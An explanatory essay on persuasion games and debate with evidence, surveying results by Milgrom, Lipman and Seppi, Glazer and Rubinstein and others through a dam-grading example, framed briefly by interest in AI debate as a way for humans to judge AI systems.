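# Debate in which claims stand until refuted, and when it reveals the truth

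## How a judge can learn from interested speakers

A persuasion game is an economic model in which people with a stake in a decision supply information to the person who makes it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used the term for regulatory decisions, courtroom battles and sales encounters, and asked how well an adversary system informs the decision-maker. A common way to handle such speakers is to believe each claim until somebody else disproves it. Whether the judge then learns the truth or accepts a lie depends on what the speakers know, what they want, what they can prove and in what order they speak.

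People who oversee AI systems care about the question because the systems often know more than the people judging their work. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes one proposed remedy, in which two AI systems argue over which answer is right and a human picks the winner.

### A dam with three possible grades

Suppose an inspector must grade a dam as low, medium or high. She does not know which grade is correct, but the owner and a neighbour who farms the land below both do. The owner wants the highest grade, because a poor one would make him pay for repairs. The neighbour wants the repairs done and so wants the lowest grade.

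The true condition of the dam is the *state*, the inspector is the *judge*, and the owner and the neighbour are the *speakers*. The speakers have *conflicting interests*, meaning that for any two grades, one speaker prefers the first and the other prefers the second. A *claim* is a statement about the state, such as "the dam is high grade", and may be false.

*Evidence* is different, because a speaker can show it only if it is consistent with the true state. A convenient way to describe a piece of evidence is to list the states in which it could exist. Four documents might bear on the dam:

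| Document | Grades at which it can exist | Claims a speaker can refute with it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey showing that the foundation has moved | low | medium, high |
| Log of leaks through the wall | low, medium | high |
| Certificate of a passed flood test | medium, high | low |
| Flawless drill cores | high | low, medium |

To *refute* a claim is to show evidence that could not exist if the claim were true. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) treats an article of evidence as a set of states, and a speaker refutes a state by presenting an article that does not contain it. Nobody can refute a true claim, because the necessary evidence does not exist. Whether somebody can refute a false claim depends on the documents. For now, we assume that each speaker holds every document that exists at the true grade.

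An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no speaker can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Full revelation* is an outcome in which the judge learns the true state, whatever it is.

### Talk without evidence

Suppose the owner has no documents and is the only person who speaks to the judge. If she believed him when he said "high", he would say "high" about every dam, including crumbling ones. The word would then carry no information, and a judge who understood this would ignore it. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for unprovable claims that a speaker loses nothing by making. Cheap talk can convey some of what the speaker knows, though typically not all of it, if his interests partly coincide with the judge's. The owner's interests do not coincide with hers at all, since he wants the top grade whatever the dam's condition.

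Bringing in the neighbour does not help the judge, because rival speakers are useful to her only if they can prove something. The neighbour has as much reason to say "low" about a sound dam as about a failing one, so she hears two predictable speeches and has no way to choose between them.

### Assuming the worst

If the owner has his documents again but the neighbour is still absent, the judge can adopt *scepticism*, which means she assumes whatever is worst for the speaker about anything he has not proved. If he shows her nothing, she grades the dam low. If he shows only the flood certificate, she grades it medium, the lowest grade a dam with that certificate can have. She grades it high only if he shows the drill cores.

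With this judge, the owner of a high-grade dam shows the cores. The owner of a medium-grade dam cannot, so he shows the certificate to avoid being taken for the owner of a low-grade one. The owner of a low-grade dam has nothing useful to show, so he stays silent, and the judge correctly infers that his dam is low-grade. Economists call this chain of disclosures unravelling. It fully reveals the truth even though the judge hears only one, thoroughly biased speaker.

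Milgrom proved a general version for a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. He may conceal data but not misreport them, so his report can be vague but not false. Write θ for the product's quality, x for the data and r(x) for the report. The salesman could always disclose x exactly, so he never chooses a report that gives the buyer a lower estimate of quality than x would. So E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for all data x. If the buyer understands the salesman's strategy, both sides of this inequality have the same average over all possible data, which is the buyer's estimate before anyone spoke. Since the right side is never lower than the left and their averages are equal, the two sides must be equal for all x. The salesman therefore conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

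If the buyer has resolved to ignore every report and the salesman makes only uninformative ones, neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to act in her own interest on any report she receives, including one she did not expect. With that requirement, known as sequential equilibrium, full disclosure is the only outcome.

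Scepticism requires the judge to know which way the speaker leans, because otherwise she cannot tell what "the worst" is. She must also know which documents could exist at each grade and be confident that the speaker holds them. If the owner may never have commissioned a flood test, his silence no longer shows that the dam's grade is low. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, let speakers be uninformed in their model because this prevents unravelling.

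The documents may also be insufficient. If there are no drill cores, for example, the owner of a high dam and the owner of a medium one show the same flood certificate, and the judge cannot tell the dams apart, however suspicious the judge is. A judge who always assumed the worst would under-grade every high dam.

### Believing what nobody refutes

Under the opposite attitude, *default acceptance*, the judge believes a claim unless someone has refuted it. *A Critical-Rationalist Approach To Premise Acceptability* (2010) holds that in ordinary life people accept what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, and that they need no reason to accept it.

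If only the owner speaks, default acceptance fails, because he claims "high" and the judge believes him. So the neighbour speaks second, and the judge accepts the owner's claim unless the neighbour refutes it with a document. Contradicting the claim without a document counts for nothing. If the neighbour does refute it, the judge adopts the grade the neighbour names instead.

If the dam is high grade, the owner says so and the neighbour cannot refute it. If it is medium, the owner would like to say "high", but the neighbour would then produce the leak log and name "low", and the owner would have no turn left to show his flood certificate. He does better to say "medium", which nobody can refute. If the dam is low, the neighbour can refute both "medium" and "high" with the foundation survey, so the judge grades it low whatever the owner says. The judge learns the truth in all three states.

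The drill cores and the flood certificate played no part in this. The neighbour bore the whole burden of proof and needed the leak log and the survey to meet it, whereas a sceptical judge relies on the owner's favourable documents. Default acceptance can therefore succeed where scepticism fails. Without drill cores, the owner cannot prove that his dam is high grade, but he does not have to, because the judge accepts his claim if the neighbour fails to refute it.

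Letting claims stand until refuted can also fail where scepticism succeeds. Without the foundation survey, the owner of a low dam can safely claim "medium", because the neighbour knows the claim is false but has no document that rules it out. The owner can also do this if the neighbour has the survey but doesn't want to use it, perhaps because he has quietly agreed to sell the owner his farm.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the facts at issue and the parties' preferences. If she is not, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even eliminate her need for sophistication and prior knowledge when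 the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In other settings, she needs both competition and scepticism.

Speakers' interests are opposed enough for full revelation if, in each state, some speaker wants that state known. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise this condition from Milgrom and Roberts. The owner wants a high grade for the dam known, and the neighbour wants a low grade known. Neither likes the medium grade best, so who wants it known depends on what the judge would otherwise believe. The neighbour does if the judge is about to say "high", and the owner does if the judge is about to say "low". Conflicting interests guarantee that somebody would always gain from correcting the judge's mistake. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, worked out how much the speakers must then be able to prove.

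Adding a second speaker can leave the judge worse off, even if the two speakers want opposite things. Kartik and colleagues show this for speakers who have different information and must pay to disclose it, as litigants pay lawyers to sort through documents. Each speaker then discloses less when he expects the other to disclose more.

### When a refutation has an answer

In the strict sense used so far, a refutation is final. If a leak log could not exist at a high-grade dam, then showing the log conclusively refutes the claim that the dam is high-grade. Real exchanges continue because the parties also dispute whether the log is what it appears to be. The judge then needs a way to determine which claims still stand at the end.

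Suppose there are four speeches. The owner claims that the dam is high grade. The neighbour produces a leak log. The owner replies that the log comes from a different dam upstream. The neighbour answers that the serial number in the log matches the gauge installed in the owner's dam.

The judge should work backward from the last speech. Nobody has answered the fourth speech, so its point about the serial number stands and defeats the owner's story about the other dam in the third. That story was the only objection to the leak log, so the log stands and defeats the opening claim. If the debate had stopped after three speeches, the same procedure would have left the owner's claim standing. When each speech attacks only the one before it, as here, the opening claim survives if the number of speeches is odd.

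Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, formalised this idea, which he traced to an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In his opening example, two people from countries at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the second's government does not recognise his. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the second's government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange ends there, the first speaker has won.

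Caminada's *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* states the test with two labels. An argument is "in" if everything that defeats it is "out", and it is "out" if at least one thing that defeats it is "in". The test covers debates that branch, so if the neighbour had raised two separate objections to the opening claim and the owner had answered only one, the claim would still fall.

Dung's procedure builds the list of surviving arguments in rounds. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, then adds those whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already on the list, and stops when a round adds nothing. For the four speeches about the dam, the first round adds the fourth speech, the second round adds the second speech, and the third adds nothing. Dung calls the result the grounded extension.

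The backward procedure starts from the last speech, and arguments that attack each other in a circle have no last speech. In Dung's example, "Nixon is a pacifist since he is a Quaker" and "Nixon is anti-pacifist since he is a Republican" attack each other. The grounded extension is empty here, so a cautious judge accepts neither argument. If speeches attack only earlier speeches, no such circle can form, and the backward procedure gives every speech a definite label.

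That label can be wrong, because the procedure takes as given which argument defeats which and considers only the arguments made before the debate ended. If the owner could have shown that someone moved the gauge from the upstream dam, but the speaking schedule (who speaks, in what order and how often) did not allow him a fifth speech, the procedure would label a true claim as defeated.

### Reasoning about motives, or following a rule

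Milgrom's buyer thinks about why the salesman said what he said. If he says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she may infer that it does not exceed it by much, because a salesman with a much better product would have said so. Her inference goes beyond what he literally said, and it is sound only if she is right about his aims and options.

A judge can instead announce a rule in advance and apply it mechanically. Heckett and Conitzer study such rules for two speakers who each want only to win. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past minimum wage increases went along with higher or lower economic productivity. She believes there were 40 increases, with 32 supporting one side and 8 the other, and that each side is equally likely to be the one with 32. She asks two economists with opposite biases for four supporting examples each, and she has time to check only those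 eight. Both economists can supply four whichever side is stronger, so she learns nothing just from the fact that they do.

An arbitrary rule can still reveal the answer. The politician might publish a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples and favour whichever economist submits the higher-ranked set. One economist has 35,960 sets to choose from and the other, who has the weaker case, has 70, so the second economist holds the top-ranked set only about once in 500 debates. The politician does all the thinking about motives when choosing the rule and has nothing to interpret during the debate. Choosing the rule can be hard, because Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a rule exists that always picks the right winner is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest of the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

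Default acceptance is also a fixed rule, and a much simpler one. In the dam example it happens to give the same conclusion a reasoning judge would reach, because in equilibrium a claim that the neighbour leaves unchallenged is true. But if the judge finds out about the sale of the farm, one who reasons about motives stops treating the neighbour's silence as evidence, while one who follows the rule still believes the owner.

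## A judge who believes every claim unless it is refuted

Default acceptance worked in the dam case because the neighbour spoke after the owner and held the right documents. Lipman and Seppi asked how much speakers must be able to prove, and how much the judge must know about them, for it to work in general. Milgrom and Roberts had allowed speakers to prove any true fact. Lipman explains in *Hotelling Lectures* (2023) that much weaker evidence is enough if the speakers' interests conflict.

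The speakers in the model all know the state and talk one after another. Each speaker's gain depends on the judge's decision and not on the state, so none has a built-in reason to be honest. An earlier version, Lipman and Seppi's *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), gives advertising, political debates, lobbying and trials as examples.

An *inference rule* is the judge's method for drawing a conclusion from the speeches. Lipman and Seppi call a rule robust if it leads her to the full truth even when she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for such a rule to exist. *Language and Economics* (Lipman 2002) restates a slightly modified version of the model with a short proof.

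### The dam, solved from the last speech

Backward induction means working out what the last speaker would do after every possible earlier speech, and then what the speaker before him would do in anticipation. For the two-speech debate about the dam, it gives these results:

| True grade | Owner's claim | Neighbour's best reply | Judge's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | cannot refute it | high |
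| high | medium | lets it stand | medium |
| high | low | lets it stand | low |
| medium | high | shows the leak log, names "low" | low |
| medium | medium | cannot refute it | medium |
| medium | low | lets it stand | low |
| low | high | shows the foundation survey, names "low" | low |
| low | medium | shows the foundation survey, names "low" | low |
| low | low | cannot refute it | low |

For each true grade, the owner picks the claim that leads to the highest conclusion. If the dam is high or medium, that claim is the truth. If it is low, all three claims lead to the same conclusion, so he gains nothing by lying.

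If the owner called a medium dam "high", the neighbour would answer with a lie of his own, so in equilibrium the owner tells the truth. If the owner overclaims anyway, out of stubbornness or because he has misjudged what the neighbour can prove, the judge grades the medium dam "low". The judge's conclusions are therefore reliable only if the speakers think ahead.

### What a speaker must show to be believed

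So far, speakers have needed no evidence for their claims, so the owner of a low dam could claim "medium" and be believed when the foundation survey did not exist. The judge can prevent this lie by requiring anyone who claims "medium" to show a flood certificate, which the owner of a medium dam has and the owner of a low dam lacks.

Lipman builds this requirement, the *burden of proof*, into a rule he calls "believe unless refuted". Let M(s) be the set of items of evidence that exist in state s. For simplicity, he assumes that every speaker has all of these items. In each speech, a speaker names a state and shows one item of evidence.

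If M(s′) contains everything in M(s) and more, nobody can refute a claim of s′ when the true state is s, because all the evidence that exists in s is consistent with s′. The judge must therefore ask the person claiming s′ for evidence that could not exist in s. For each state s, let B(s) be the set of items in M(s) that do not exist in any state whose evidence is a proper subset of M(s). To claim s, a speaker must show an item from B(s).

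The judge conditionally accepts the first claim that meets its burden of proof. She keeps it until a later speaker refutes it, and then conditionally accepts the refuter's claim instead, if that also meets its burden. When the speeches are over, she adopts the claim she last accepted. If a speaker names a state but gives too little evidence for it, she treats the speech as a claim of some other state that the evidence does support. She can use any rule to choose that state, as long as the speakers know the rule.

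Lipman's condition on the evidence is called *refutability*. For any two different states s and s′, one of the following must hold:

- M(s′) contains everything in M(s) and something more.
- B(s) contains at least one item that M(s′) lacks.

(The formula printed in the essay omits a "not", but the proof relies on the version here.) If the true state is s, the burden of proof blocks the false claims covered by the first line. For every other false claim, a single item of evidence must both refute it and meet the burden of proof for the truth. Refutability fails if two states have the same evidence, because neither line can then hold.

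The word "single" matters when the survey does not exist and the dam is medium. The certificate then meets the burden of proof for "medium" but does not refute "high", and the leak log refutes "high" but does not meet the burden for "medium". A speaker limited to one document per speech cannot do both, but a speaker who can show the two together can.

Lipman and Seppi called the condition that a speaker can show all his evidence at once "full reports". Lipman notes that Bull and Watson later called an equivalent condition normality. With full reports, refutability holds whenever no two states have exactly the same evidence. All the evidence available in the true state can also be available in another state only if that state has additional evidence, and the burden of proof deals with that case.

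Refutability can also hold without full reports. In one of Lipman's examples, the state is a list of results and each speaker can demonstrate only a few of them. For instance, a machine may have passed or failed each of ten tests, and each speaker may be able to show only one result. Any false list is wrong about at least one test, and showing that test's result refutes the whole list. The judge can therefore learn all ten results even though each speaker can prove only one.

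His other example concerns profits. A company that earned $5 million can show receipts for that amount or any smaller one, but it can never prove that it has hidden nothing. If somebody understates the profits, a rival can refute the claim by showing more receipts. Nobody can refute an overstatement, because the company might have hidden the difference. The burden of proof rules out overstatements instead, because anyone who claims $7 million must show receipts for that amount.

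### The theorem

There may be any number of speakers, and the speaking order may be fixed or may depend on what people say. The only requirement on the schedule is that every speaker gets at least one turn, whatever the others do. The speakers must have conflicting interests, but the judge doesn't need to know anything else about their preferences.

The theorem is that if refutability holds and the judge uses the rule, she infers the true state in every equilibrium among the speakers.

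To prove it, suppose the true state is s but in some equilibrium the judge ends up believing a false claim, s′. Because interests conflict, at least one speaker would rather the judge believed s. That speaker gets a turn at some point, and we let s″ be the claim that stands when the turn begins.

The claim s″ cannot be the truth, because nobody could have refuted a true claim later and the judge would have ended up believing it. Nor can s″ be a state whose evidence contains all of M(s) and more, because whoever claimed it would have had to show something that does not exist in s. Refutability then guarantees that B(s) contains an item that refutes s″. The speaker can show that item and name s. This meets the burden of proof, and nobody can refute s afterwards, so the judge ends up believing s. The speaker prefers this outcome, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium. At least one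 equilibrium exists, and backward induction will find one, because the debate is finite and everybody hears every earlier speech.

The standing claim s″ need not be the lie that the judge would eventually have believed. Suppose the dam is medium, all four documents exist, and the owner has a third speech after the neighbour's reply. The owner opens by calling his own dam low. The neighbour wants a low grade, but if he leaves this claim standing, the owner will use his last speech to refute "low" with the flood certificate and name "high", and the neighbour will have no speech left in which to show the leak log. The neighbour should therefore show the flood certificate himself and name "medium", which the owner cannot refute.

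So when all speakers hold the same evidence, it does not matter who speaks last. A speaker needs only one turn to establish the truth, and it stays established after that.

To apply the burden of proof, the judge must know which evidence exists in which state. Otherwise she cannot tell what to demand from a speaker who claims "medium". Unlike a sceptical judge, she doesn't need to know which way each speaker leans.

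### A claim that is worth more than 500 documents

Lipman uses a damages case to show that a speaker with no evidence can be valuable to the judge. The judge must set damages at a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The plaintiff, who has no evidence, wants the highest figure, and the defendant wants the lowest. The defendant cannot prove the correct figure, but he can pick any one wrong figure and prove it wrong.

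Suppose the judge has time for two messages. If she lets the defendant send both, because only he can prove anything, his two pieces of evidence rule out only two figures. Lipman shows that in any equilibrium of this kind, there is some pair of messages from which the judge learns only their literal content, which leaves her with at least 998 possibilities.

If the plaintiff names a figure first and the defendant then replies, the judge learns the exact amount. She accepts the plaintiff's figure unless the defendant refutes it. If the defendant does, she adopts the defendant's figure or assumes the worst for the plaintiff. The plaintiff therefore does best to name the true figure. These two messages give the judge more information than the defendant alone could give in 500.

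The defendant's evidence becomes so powerful because he knows the plaintiff's claim and can choose evidence to refute it. In his lecture, Lipman uses a version with two lawyers to show that the judge does not even need to know the range of possible damages. He also notes that full revelation is impossible if the lawyers speak at the same time.

To see why, suppose that they spoke simultaneously and that the judge always learned the truth. Suppose she heard the speech the plaintiff makes when damages are 200 and the speech the defendant makes when damages are 100. She could not set damages above 100, or the plaintiff would make the same speech when the true figure is 100. She could not set them below 200, or the defendant would make his same speech when the true figure is 200. No figure meets both requirements, so this pair of speeches must be impossible. The evidence the defendant shows when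 damages are 100 must therefore rule out 200. By the same reasoning, it must rule out every other figure above 100, but one item of evidence rules out only one figure.

Having the defendant speak first does not help. The plaintiff would hear his evidence and then make whichever claim led to the highest award, so the judge would learn nothing from her claim.

In the dam example, the owner and the neighbour can speak at the same time without harm, because the neighbour can show the right document without first hearing the owner. If the dam is low, the survey refutes both possible overclaims, and if it is medium, the leak log refutes the only one. The order of speeches matters when a speaker must choose which lie to refute.

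Speaking in turn is not always an advantage. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) considers people who persuade by choosing which experiments to run. Moving simultaneously guarantees full revelation for at least as wide a range of preferences as moving in sequence. In *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) study announcements that people can back with proof, and characterise when these can reveal everything. In the equilibria they study, listeners who hear an unexpected announcement settle on one explanation of what the speaker knows, much as the sceptical inspector assumed the lowest grade consistent with the owner's documents.

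### Who wants to object, who can, and who still has a turn

Lipman's proof gives all speakers the same evidence. In practice they often hold different documents, and a simpler argument, offered here only as an illustration, shows what then matters. Let the debate continue until nobody wants to object. Anyone who refutes a claim must name one of the states that the evidence has not yet ruled out. The judge ends with the truth if, for every false claim that might stand, at least one speaker

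- would rather she believed the truth than that claim,
- holds evidence that refutes it, and
- still has a turn.

That speaker can always refute the false claim and name the true state, so in equilibrium the debate cannot end on a false claim. The debate must end, because each refutation rules out at least one state and never the true one. With n states there can be at most n − 1 refutations, which is two in the dam case and 999 in the damages case.

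The speakers may still lie along the way. In a debate without a fixed end, the owner of a medium dam can say "high", the neighbour can show the leak log and say "low", and the owner can then show the flood certificate and say "medium". The owner's first lie only loses him time, whereas in the two-speech debate it would have left him with "low" instead of "medium".

Now suppose the neighbour runs a lakeside hotel instead of a farm and, like the owner, wants a high grade. If the dam is medium, both have the leak log but neither wants to show it, so the claim of "high" stands, even if more hotel keepers join the debate.

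Speakers can have conflicting interests even when no two of them are outright opponents. Suppose the owner prefers high to medium and medium to low. A contractor prefers medium, then low, then high, because it would most like the work of strengthening the dam, would settle for demolishing it, and gets no work if the dam is left alone. A canoe club prefers low, then high, then medium, because it wants the dam demolished but would rather see it left alone than have the river closed for strengthening work. Any two of these speakers agree about some pair of grades. The owner and the contractor, for example, both prefer medium to low. But the three together have conflicting interests, because for every mistake the judge could make, at least one of them would prefer the truth. If the canoe club is absent, nobody will object when the owner calls a low dam medium.

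Even opposed speakers cannot help the judge tell two states apart if the evidence is the same in both. Without the foundation survey, the judge could still separate low dams from medium ones by demanding the flood certificate. If nobody has run a flood test either, the only document for both kinds of dam is a leak log. The owner and the neighbour have the same aims and the same document in both cases, so they can make the same speeches about a low dam as about a medium one. The judge can learn only that the dam is not high.

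A false claim can also stand when the evidence against it exists, because no one speaker has both that evidence and a reason to use it. Suppose the owner has the only copy of the leak log and calls a medium dam "high". The neighbour wants to refute him but can't without the log, and the owner has no reason to reveal it. The judge gets the wrong grade even though the speakers' interests conflict.

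A badly designed schedule can have the same effect. Suppose the owner correctly calls his dam "medium" and the neighbour has nothing to refute. The judge then lets the owner change his claim freely in a closing speech, and he changes it to "high". The neighbour would show the leak log, but his turn has passed. Lipman's rule prevents this by allowing a speaker to replace an accepted claim only if he refutes it, and the owner cannot refute "medium" when it is true.

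### Fines in place of motives

Some of these failures disappear if the judge can make speakers pay money. Economists who work on *implementation* design sets of rules, called mechanisms, under which every equilibrium produces the decision the designer wants. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) extended this work to people who can support their statements with evidence, and identified a simple condition the evidence must satisfy.

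The condition, called measurability, is that at least one speaker must have different evidence in any two states where the judge wants to make different decisions. Otherwise, speakers whose preferences are the same in every state would behave identically in both. For a judge who wants to learn the exact state from speakers with identical evidence and full reports, measurability and refutability amount to the same requirement, that no two states have the same evidence. Fines let the judge do without conflicting interests and get evidence from people who would rather hide it, but they do not let her separate states that leave identical evidence.

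*Direct Implementation with Evidence* gives a mechanism that does this with two or more speakers, provided they can make full reports. In its main example, a government must decide whether to allow a building project. A construction firm wants to build, and an environmental organisation wants the government to scrap the project. Both know that the threat to the environment is medium. The firm has a study that rules out a low threat, while the organisation has no evidence that helps its case. If the threat were high, both could prove it.

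The paper sorts lies by who can refute them:

- If the organisation said "low", the firm could refute it. This is an other-refutable lie.
- If the firm said "low", only the firm itself could refute it. This is a self-refutable lie.
- If either said "high", nobody could refute it. This is a nonrefutable lie.

The firm wants to claim that the threat is low, and the organisation wants to claim that it is high. A burden of proof would stop the organisation, because it cannot produce the proof that would exist if the threat were high. But default acceptance would not make the firm hand over its study.

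In the mechanism, both parties simultaneously name a state and show evidence, and the government acts on the state named by one of them, chosen in advance. Suppose that neither party would pay as much as a dollar to change the decision. With two speakers, the payments are as follows:

- A speaker whose claim the other refutes pays the other $5.
- A speaker pays $2 if anybody has failed to show all the evidence they would have if the speaker's claim were true.
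- A speaker pays $1 if the two claims imply different things about what evidence that speaker holds.
- If anybody's claim lacks full support, each speaker pays up to $1 more, and pays less the more states their own evidence rules out.

The $5 payment deters other-refutable lies. Suppose the organisation says "high". Neither party can show proof of a high threat, so the claim lacks support and the organisation owes $2. The lack of support also triggers the last payment, which gives the firm a reason to hand over its study. Once the firm does so, the organisation could say "medium" with full support. It would save $2 and lose less than $1 from the change in the decision and at most $1 from disagreeing with the firm.

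Ruling out the firm's lie takes one more step. The organisation will now say "medium". If the firm hides its study, that claim lacks support and the firm pays for showing too little, so it does better to show the study. But if it still says "low", its claim implies that it has no such study, while the organisation's claim implies that it does. This mismatch costs the firm $1, more than the decision is worth to it. So the firm also says "medium", and in equilibrium nobody pays anything.

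The judge therefore doesn't need a speaking schedule or opposition between the speakers, but she must be able to threaten fines larger than the stakes. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* shows that the fines can be as small as she likes if there are at least three speakers and the scheme uses lotteries. Small fines make the scheme more plausible for a court or a government, although the speakers still have to follow a much longer chain of reasoning than the owner of the dam did.

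Other results relax what counts as evidence. *Implementation with partial provability* reports that Ben-Porath and Lipman's conclusions still hold if speakers can forge documents, as long as forgery has some downside for them. Kartik and Tercieux study evidence that is merely harder to produce in some states than in others. A decision rule must then satisfy a condition they call evidence-monotonicity. They find that every decision rule satisfies it in some settings, such as when speakers slightly prefer honesty.

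### Evidence that exists only by chance

All these mechanisms assume that the state determines which documents exist. Often it does not, because an investigator may or may not find anything. Suppose the neighbour of a medium dam has the leak log with probability q, and the owner does not know whether the neighbour has it. A high grade is worth 1 to the owner, a medium grade v and a low grade 0. In the two-speech debate, the owner gets v for certain if he tells the truth. If he claims a high grade, he gets 1 when the neighbour has no log and 0 otherwise, which averages 1 − q. He therefore lies if 1 − q is greater than v. If v is one half, default acceptance fails when the neighbour is more likely to lack the log than to have it.

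The judge could fine anyone whose claim a rival refutes, but the fine would have to be large when refutation is unlikely. In *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, Banerjee and Chen (2022) give the example of a lie that a rival can refute only 10% of the time. Deterring it may take a penalty of $10 or more when the stakes are $1. Their mechanism avoids such large penalties by asking each speaker to forecast whether another speaker will refute the claim everyone agrees on. If someone forecasts a refutation, the mechanism introduces payments that give everyone an incentive to hand over all their evidence. These payments need only be about as large as the stakes.

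A new kind of lie also becomes possible when chance determines whether a party has evidence. Banerjee and Chen describe a plaintiff who may have a document proving that damages are not low. She has it 60% of the time if damages are medium and 40% of the time if they are high. The defendant has no evidence. Because these probabilities differ, it might seem that a judge could use the document to tell medium damages from high, at least with a clever enough system of payments.

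But a plaintiff with medium damages can hide the document one third of the time she has it. She then shows it 40% of the time, as often as she would if damages were high. No evidence refutes "high", and how often she shows the document doesn't reveal that damages are medium. Banerjee and Chen call this a *perfect deception*. They prove that a mechanism can produce the desired decisions, whatever the speakers' preferences, if and only if no perfect deception connects two states in which the desired decisions differ.

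A small change to the evidence can make the deception impossible. Suppose that when damages are high, the plaintiff occasionally has a second document that proves they are high. If damages are medium, she can never show that document, so she cannot reproduce the pattern of evidence that high damages would produce. Nobody can refute her claim that damages are high, because an honest plaintiff would often lack the second document too, but somebody who knows the truth can bet against that pattern appearing.

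Banerjee and Chen explain the bet with a pack of cards. One person draws a card and reports its colour, and another knows that a black card is missing. The second person offers to receive 99 cents if the card is red and pay $1 if it is black. With a full pack, this bet loses half a cent on average. With 26 red cards and 25 black ones, it gains about one and a half cents. Only somebody who knows that the pack is incomplete would want to make the bet, so the offer is evidence that a black card is missing, even though no single card could prove it.

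## When speakers can raise only a few arguments

In Lipman's model, speakers can make any claim, and a rival needs only one piece of evidence to refute a false one. Speakers in many debates have less freedom. A party in court has to produce witnesses, a scientist has to explain findings, and the judge has limited time. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked how often a judge would decide wrongly if speakers had to prove every point they made and she had time for only two.

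### Five tests and time for two results

Suppose the inspector must decide whether the dam needs repairs, and five tests bear on the question. Each result favours either the owner, who wants no repairs, or the neighbour, who wants them. The right decision is the one most results favour. The results are independent and equally likely to go either way, so there are 32 equally likely states. Both speakers know all five results, and the inspector knows none.

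To make an argument, a speaker shows one result that favours him. He cannot fake a result or show one that favours his opponent. With time for three arguments, the inspector could ask the owner for three favourable results and side with him only if he produced them, and she would never be wrong. Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two arguments. The inspector announces in advance which arguments will win, and the best rule for each speaking schedule gives these results:

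| Speaking schedule | Wrong decisions in 32 states |
|---|---|
| The owner shows two results and the neighbour says nothing | 4 |
| Each shows one result at the same time | 5 (on average) |
| The owner shows one result, then the neighbour shows one | 3 |

If only the owner speaks and any two favourable results are enough, he wins wrongly in all ten states where he has exactly two. The inspector does better if she accepts only certain pairs. For example, she can put tests 1, 2 and 3 in one group and tests 4 and 5 in another, and require two favourable results from the same group. An owner with three favourable results always has two in one group, so he never loses wrongly. He wins wrongly only if his two favourable results are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. Each pair she accepts lets him win wrongly in one state, but if she accepts fewer than four pairs, she wrongly rejects owners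 with three favourable results in enough states that she makes more mistakes overall.

When both speak at once, one of the best rules puts the tests in a circle, with test 5 next to test 1. The neighbour wins only if the result he shows is next to the owner's. An owner with three adjacent results shows the middle one and wins. If only tests 1 and 2 favour the owner, the neighbour could answer result 1 with result 5, or result 2 with result 3, but he doesn't know which one the owner will show, so he has to guess and loses half the time. Ten states lead to this kind of guessing, so the inspector makes five wrong decisions on average.

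### Why speaking in turn does best

If the neighbour hears the owner first, he can choose his reply to fit. Glazer and Rubinstein give this optimal rule:

| Result the owner shows | Results with which the neighbour wins | The owner wins if he has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

The owner wins when he should lose in two states, one where he has only results 1 and 2 and one where he has only results 3 and 4. He loses when he should win in one state, where he has only results 1, 3 and 5.

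An owner speaking alone can never prove more than two results. Here he proves one, and the neighbour's failure to give a winning reply can prove two more. An owner who shows result 2 implicitly claims that results 2, 3 and 5 all favour him, and the inspector believes this unless the neighbour refutes it, so the rule is a form of default acceptance applied to implied claims.

The inspector still makes mistakes because the owner has only five possible openings, while ten sets of three results would entitle him to win. If every opening stood for a set of three, five sets would have no opening, and the owner would lose wrongly in five states. An opening that stands for only two results, such as 1 and 2, covers all three sets of three that contain both. But it also lets the owner win wrongly in one state, where he has those two results and no others. With one such opening there are at least four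 mistakes, and with two there are at least three. Three or more such openings produce at least three wrong wins by themselves, so no rule can reduce the number of mistakes below three.

Giving the owner more ways to open removes the mistakes. Suppose he may also concede a test by showing a result that favours the neighbour. He then has ten openings, one for each set of three tests. With the tests arranged in a circle, showing a favourable result counts as claiming that test and the next two, while conceding a test counts as claiming the one before it and the two after it. The neighbour wins only if he can show that one of the three claimed tests favours him. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the right speaker then wins in every state.

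They also describe a simpler debate in which the inspector always makes the right decision, although she doesn't learn all five results. The owner names three tests without showing their results, and the neighbour wins only if he shows that one of the three favours him. The inspector needs to check at most one result. As in Lipman's damages case, a claim without evidence helps the judge because it tells the other speaker what to refute.

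### Replies that concede a point

A counterargument in this model never contradicts the argument it answers, because both are true, but its force still depends on which argument it answers. If the owner shows result 1, the neighbour wins by showing result 2 and loses by showing result 3, although results 2 and 3 are equally strong evidence about which side has the majority. He loses with result 3 because showing it amounts to admitting that he does not have result 2.

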